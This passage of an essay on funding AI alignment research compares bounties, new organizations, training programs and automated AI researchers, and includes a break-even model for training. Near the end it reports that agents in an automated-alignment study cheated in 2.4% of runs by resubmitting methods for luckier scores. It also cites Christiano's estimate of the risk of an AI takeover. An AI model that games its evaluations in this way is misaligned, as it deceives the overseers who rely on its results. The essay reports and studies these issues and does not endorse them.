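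Neel Nanda, who mentors for MATS, replied that checking answers takes so long that he would expect an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent on bounties. He also thought it was hard to write questions that are both important and precise enough. Kane's alternative was a prediction market, in which people bet on future events. An organization would bet that no paper on the question would reach a certain number of citations. Researchers with a good answer would bet the other way just before publishing, and would collect the money if their paper reached that number. But citations take a year or more to accumulate, and people with well-known colleagues get them more easily.

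Another reply was that researchers need money for rent while they work. Someone with a grant of £40,000 a year could justify nine months of work for a probable extra £20,000. Without the grant, they could not work unpaid for nine months for a probable £60,000, because failure would leave them broke. Bounties therefore suit people who already have a salary, and many of the people Kane wants to help do not have one.

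### New organizations

Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that people who start research groups and training programs do more for the field than individual researchers. When he wrote, applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by 50 percent a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by 25 percent. At 25 percent a year, the field would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large, which would take growth of 33 to 78 percent a year over the same period. In his view, the people who worry most about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, so few of them start organizations unless someone encourages them.

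In a forum post, tilmanr argues that even ambitious growth at the existing fellowships would not produce enough researchers, so people should start new ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Kidd. He wants more organizations too, but only if their founders have shown in writing that they understand the problem. Otherwise, he expects many young founders to end up selling training material to AI companies. He also doubts that a growing field can simply filter out weak candidates, because people who feel entitled to its money will learn to look like strong candidates.

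They disagreed about MATS itself. Habryka thought that the typical participant had become worse with each recent group, and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in 2022 to 4.3 percent in 2025, while mentors' ratings and job placements had improved. Habryka thought the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd was describing skill at machine-learning experiments, while Habryka was looking for judgment about which experiments matter.

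Kidd counts about 150 organizations that promote AI safety and only two startups from the same community that sell training data or environments, so Habryka's fear looks exaggerated so far, though Habryka expects many more such startups within a year or two. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* is more hopeful about companies, citing cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible. But customers pay for security because they suffer when it fails. An AI company's customers would bear only a small part of the harm from a badly misaligned system, so the market may pay for much less alignment research than the world needs.

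Founders also need staff. A new organization that hires its senior researchers from an older one adds little at first, and only founders who recruit from outside the field ease the shortage of supervisors.

### Copying Warren Weaver

Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research funding, urged the OpenAI Foundation in May 2026 to copy Weaver. By his account, Weaver put about 80 percent of his division's budget into molecular biology for two decades, then moved on to crop research once others were ready to fund molecular biology. Gilliam wants the foundation to find a few people with similar judgment and let each spend heavily on one very young field for years. Weaver had little to show for his money at first, and Gilliam thinks most foundations lack the patience for that.

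Weaver's own accounts suggest the money was less concentrated, since experimental biology received only 55 percent of his program's funding from 1932 to 1959. That period includes the later crop research, so Gilliam's figure for the earlier years could still be right. Gilliam also relies on the Nobel Prize count, which has no comparison group.

Gilliam was writing about science in general, and his examples were new fields, scientific instruments and hands-on experimental work. His advice carries over to alignment only in part. Weaver's strategy took twenty years, and he could hire trained physicists whose universities kept paying them and whom few other funders wanted for biology. Alignment can draw on machine-learning researchers, but AI companies also want them and pay far more than universities do.

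### When a trainee repays the cost

A simple calculation shows how long a funder must wait before training produces more research than it displaces. Suppose a funder can either train a newcomer or pay an established researcher to work now. Training the newcomer uses money that would have paid for *k* years of the established researcher's work, plus *m* research-years of mentors' time. The newcomer starts useful work after *d* years, and from then on the program adds *a* research-years every year. This is an average over all trainees, counting dropouts and people who would have entered the field anyway as zero.

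After T years, the training has added a(T − d) research-years and cost k + m. The two are equal when

T = d + (k + m) / a.

With illustrative values of k = 0.5, m = 0.3, d = 1 and a = 0.4, the trainee breaks even after 1 + 0.8/0.4 = 3 years. An a of 0.4 could mean that 80 percent of trainees take jobs in the field, 40 percent would have done so without the program, and those who take jobs are as productive as the researcher the money would otherwise have supported.

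| Case | k | m | d | a | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Cheaper program | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Twice as much mentoring | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Two years before useful work | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Most trainees would have come anyway | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 6.3 |
| More mentoring, a longer wait and a low a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.15 | 9.3 |

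The result depends most on a, the share of trainees who would have entered the field anyway, and funders know less about a than about any other input. If a is 65 percent instead of 40 percent, the wait more than doubles.

The formula also assumes that someone else pays the trainee's later salary, as universities did for the professors whom the Whitaker Foundation helped them hire. In alignment, an AI company often pays it. That saves a foundation money, but Habryka would count many of those jobs as worth little or even harmful, which makes *a* smaller.

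If the same funder must pay the salary, the answer depends on how hard it is to hire. Where good researchers are always available at the going rate, training never breaks even, because the money for the trainee's salary could have hired someone else. Where they are scarce, extra money mostly raises pay, so a new person is worth more. With a fixed salary budget and an elasticity of supply e, the model from the studies of fellowships and grants gives

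T = d + (ke + m(1 + e)) / a.

In the base case, training breaks even after about 2.2 years if e is 0.2, 3.8 years if e is 1, and 5.8 years if e is 2. A funder who can't fill research jobs at a good salary should therefore favor training, and one with many excellent unfunded applications should fund research. Alignment funders seem to face both situations at once, since senior posts stay empty while junior researchers compete for jobs.

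### If there is little time left

At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview, he put the risk over the next year at about 10 percent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if companies do not slow down.

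In the base case, a trainee who starts today takes three years to break even. A funder who is sure that human research will stop mattering by then should stop training people and spend everything on research now. But Christiano's figures give a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year, and many people expect slower change. Kidd was planning for the next eight years.

A funder can allow for both possibilities. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that new human research matters for only one more year. In that case a trainee has produced nothing and the funder has lost 0.8 research-years. If in the other two cases it matters for eight years, the trainee adds 0.4 × 7 − 0.8 = 2 research-years. The average gain is

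(2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 0.8 ≈ 1.1 research-years,

so training wins comfortably. If the longer period is only four years, the gain in those cases is 0.4 research-years and the average is exactly zero.

Research done in the shorter period may be worth more, because each result could affect the systems that decide the outcome. If the alternative is eight years, that research would have to be worth five times as much for research grants to match training. Someone who accepts Christiano's view of the danger could well believe it is. The calculation also assumes that trainees stay useful for all eight years, which depends on what AI systems can do by then.

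Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and methods from being stolen. A pause would lengthen the time available for alignment work and make training people more valuable. A funder who expects its other grants to help bring about a pause should assume a longer period.

### What AI agents can already do

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has "far more exciting research directions than researchers." They were introducing AI agents that do the research themselves, though the shortage could also be an argument for training people. The agents ran for 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

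A later experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with people. It covered ten failures that public tests can measure, such as deception, flattery of users, and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would read earlier results, propose a way to retrain a small open model, train it for about half an hour and see its score. A separate check threw out methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

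Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the alignment failures studied. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from six researchers closed 20 percent on average.

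The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure and so partly luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. But 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems with a clear score, experienced people's advice about where to begin did not measurably improve the results.

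Judging which problems are worth working on is a different skill, and the models are much worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. They kept only pairs where the researchers had a strong preference, and estimated that another experienced person would agree with the researchers 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would do that well about once in 25 tries.

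*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong, and one reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Other tests give similar results, though. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51 percent on choices between research directions, which is about chance. They averaged 58 percent on one set of engineering choices and 36 percent on another, so their difficulty extends beyond research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a blinded study in which experts compared AI proposals and human papers that fell outside the directions the research community later took. The experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed.

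### New researchers, mentors and computing

Agents have already taken over much of the work that juniors used to do. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now writes almost all of Anthropic's research code and does most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models did in tests. If agents double the output of established researchers but do nothing for newcomers, the base-case trainee breaks even after five years instead of three, because the money and mentors' time spent on training could otherwise have produced twice as much research. If agents double only newcomers' output, by supplying the coding skill they lack, the trainee breaks even after two years. If everyone's output doubles, the break-even time stays at three years.

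Mentors' time probably becomes more valuable. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, and someone has to decide which lines of work deserve attention when test scores can't settle it. Leike thinks research taste, the ability to pick good problems and approaches, may become the bottleneck. That is a reason for the best people to do research and direct agents instead of teaching. But the field also needs more people with taste, which is a reason for them to teach, since Kidd reports that many mentors think taste comes from working on real projects. Either way, a program that trained people mainly to carry out experiments would be a poor investment.

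Agents may also reduce the mentoring each person needs. One student with no PhD or prestigious affiliation published a first alignment paper from experiments on home equipment, and credited AI systems with filling some of the gaps a mentor would normally cover. If m falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the base-case trainee breaks even after 2.5 years.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, draws the opposite conclusion from short timelines. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he argues that funders should spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field for the next two or three years. Better salaries and faster hiring could not absorb that much money in time, so he would spend it on automated research. A researcher who costs $150 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year costs as much as about 13,600 hours of agent time at $22 an hour. *The Sweet Lesson* goes further and favors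 safety research that improves as computing power grows, including some methods for finding out what a model has learned.

Money for AI agents' computing works best on questions with measurable answers, and AI companies have the strongest reasons to pay for that work themselves. Anthropic ran both of the agent experiments. A foundation that bought computing for the same problems might change little. Paying people to build tests for failures that nobody can yet measure would give agents at any organization new problems to work on. Chen and colleagues list rare and newly discovered failures among the main limits on their method. They also expect that studying failures that appear only over days of work would require long, expensive experiments, which would slow the agents down.

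Money spent this way could also do harm if people fail to catch the agents' mistakes. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI output. But the forum writer tilmanr points out that when automated research shapes the next generation of models, its errors carry over into the systems that do the next round of research. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' runs, mostly agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

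Chen Yueh-Han, first author on the agent study, and Hasan Baig, first author on the TASTE study, both did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. A grant to that program would have paid for both training researchers and automating research.
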